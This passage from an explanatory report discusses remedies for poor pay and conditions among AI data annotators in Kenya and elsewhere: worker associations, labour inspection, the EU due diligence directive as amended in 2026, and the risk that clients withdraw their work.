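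Kenya's Data Labelers Association campaigns for better pay, benefits and mental health services and an end to harsh NDAs. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the association held one of its largest events in Nairobi in February 2026 to sign up members and help them tell their stories. The association can organise workers and publicise their conditions, but without recognition from employers it has no agreement to enforce. Workers can also use the courts, and Fairwork reports that 35 people linked to the Africa Tech Workers movement have challenged the Kenyan bill that would limit clients' liability.

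There is some evidence that organising works. The American workers on Google's project at Appen won a raise of almost 50%, and Spanish unions negotiated the redundancy terms in Barcelona. In both cases the client left anyway, so unions probably need agreements that cover several suppliers or the client itself.

### Labour inspection

Unlike researchers, a Kenyan labour officer can examine an employer's wage records without the employer's consent. This makes inspection the most direct remedy for unpaid overtime, which leaves traces in those records.

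Inspectors can enforce only what the law requires. In the Philippines, the Department of Labor and Employment and the Philippine Economic Zone Authority oversee the outsourcing industry, but Fairwork notes that existing protections often don't cover living wages, job strain and job security. Fairwork gave Appen no point for a living wage, although the company complied with the regional minimum wage. Inspectors also have little power over a client abroad that sets the price and deadline.

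There seem to be no published results from inspections of Kenyan data-work firms. Inspectors may have found little, or perhaps nobody asked them to inspect. A union could find out by filing a complaint supported by dated rosters and payslips, then publishing what the labour office did.

### Due diligence law after the 2026 changes

Due diligence laws require companies to look for harm in their supply chains and act on it. The EU adopted such a directive in 2024 but narrowed it in February 2026. According to the European Commission, it now covers EU companies with at least 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, and foreign companies with at least €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU. ESG Dive cites a law firm's estimate that the change removed 70% of the companies previously covered. Google and Meta are almost certainly large enough to be covered, but many smaller buyers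 of data annotation are not.

Member states have to apply the rules from 26 July 2029. National authorities will be able to issue orders and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It will be harder for workers to sue, because the European Union removed the common rules on civil liability and they will have to rely on each country's own law. Anyone who wins is still entitled to full compensation.

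Under the amended directive, companies should first search broadly for likely risks, using information that is reasonably available to them. They generally don't have to question suppliers at this stage, so a client could miss abuses that nobody has made public. This makes published investigations more important, since a client that has read about unpaid overtime in Nairobi can hardly claim it had no reason to look there.

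Where the risks are serious, the client has to investigate further. It can ask a supplier with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only if it can't reasonably get that information elsewhere. This limit would have applied to Sama, which had roughly 3,300 workers in East Africa. But it would rarely stop a client from asking for payroll records, because the supplier is usually the only source. Companies also have to consult affected workers and their representatives, including unions, when they identify harm, plan a response and design remedies.

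Nobody can know yet whether any of this will improve conditions in data work. France has had its own due diligence law since 2017, and the CGT's formal notice to Teleperformance looks like the first step towards a case under it. Such a case could provide evidence years before the EU rules apply, unless France first narrows its law to match them, as the amended directive allows.

### Whether pressure drives clients and jobs away

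The most serious objection to all these measures is that the workers may lose their jobs. After Meta withdrew from Sama and Sama closed, a worker in Nairobi could reasonably conclude that keeping a bad job was better than having its conditions documented and then losing it.

By contrast, Equidem's *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns* argues that Meta should have corrected the harms but avoided accountability by cutting ties. This is a fair criticism of Meta, but it doesn't answer the worker's concern that a client may behave badly when criticised.

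The danger is greater when only one supplier has to raise its costs, because the client can then move the work to a competitor. The client gains much less by moving the work if it has to meet the same standard with every supplier. Higher costs might still lead the client to buy less annotation or automate more of it, but the living-wage increase at Sama would have added only about 3% to the price that OpenAI paid in 2021.

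The EU directive also addresses hasty exits. If a client depends heavily on a supplier and has tried everything else to end severe harm there, it should suspend the relationship as a last resort and keep working with the supplier on a solution. Suspension is better than leaving, but the supplier still goes months without orders. Unless the client keeps paying wages during that time, the annotators will again be waiting for work without pay.
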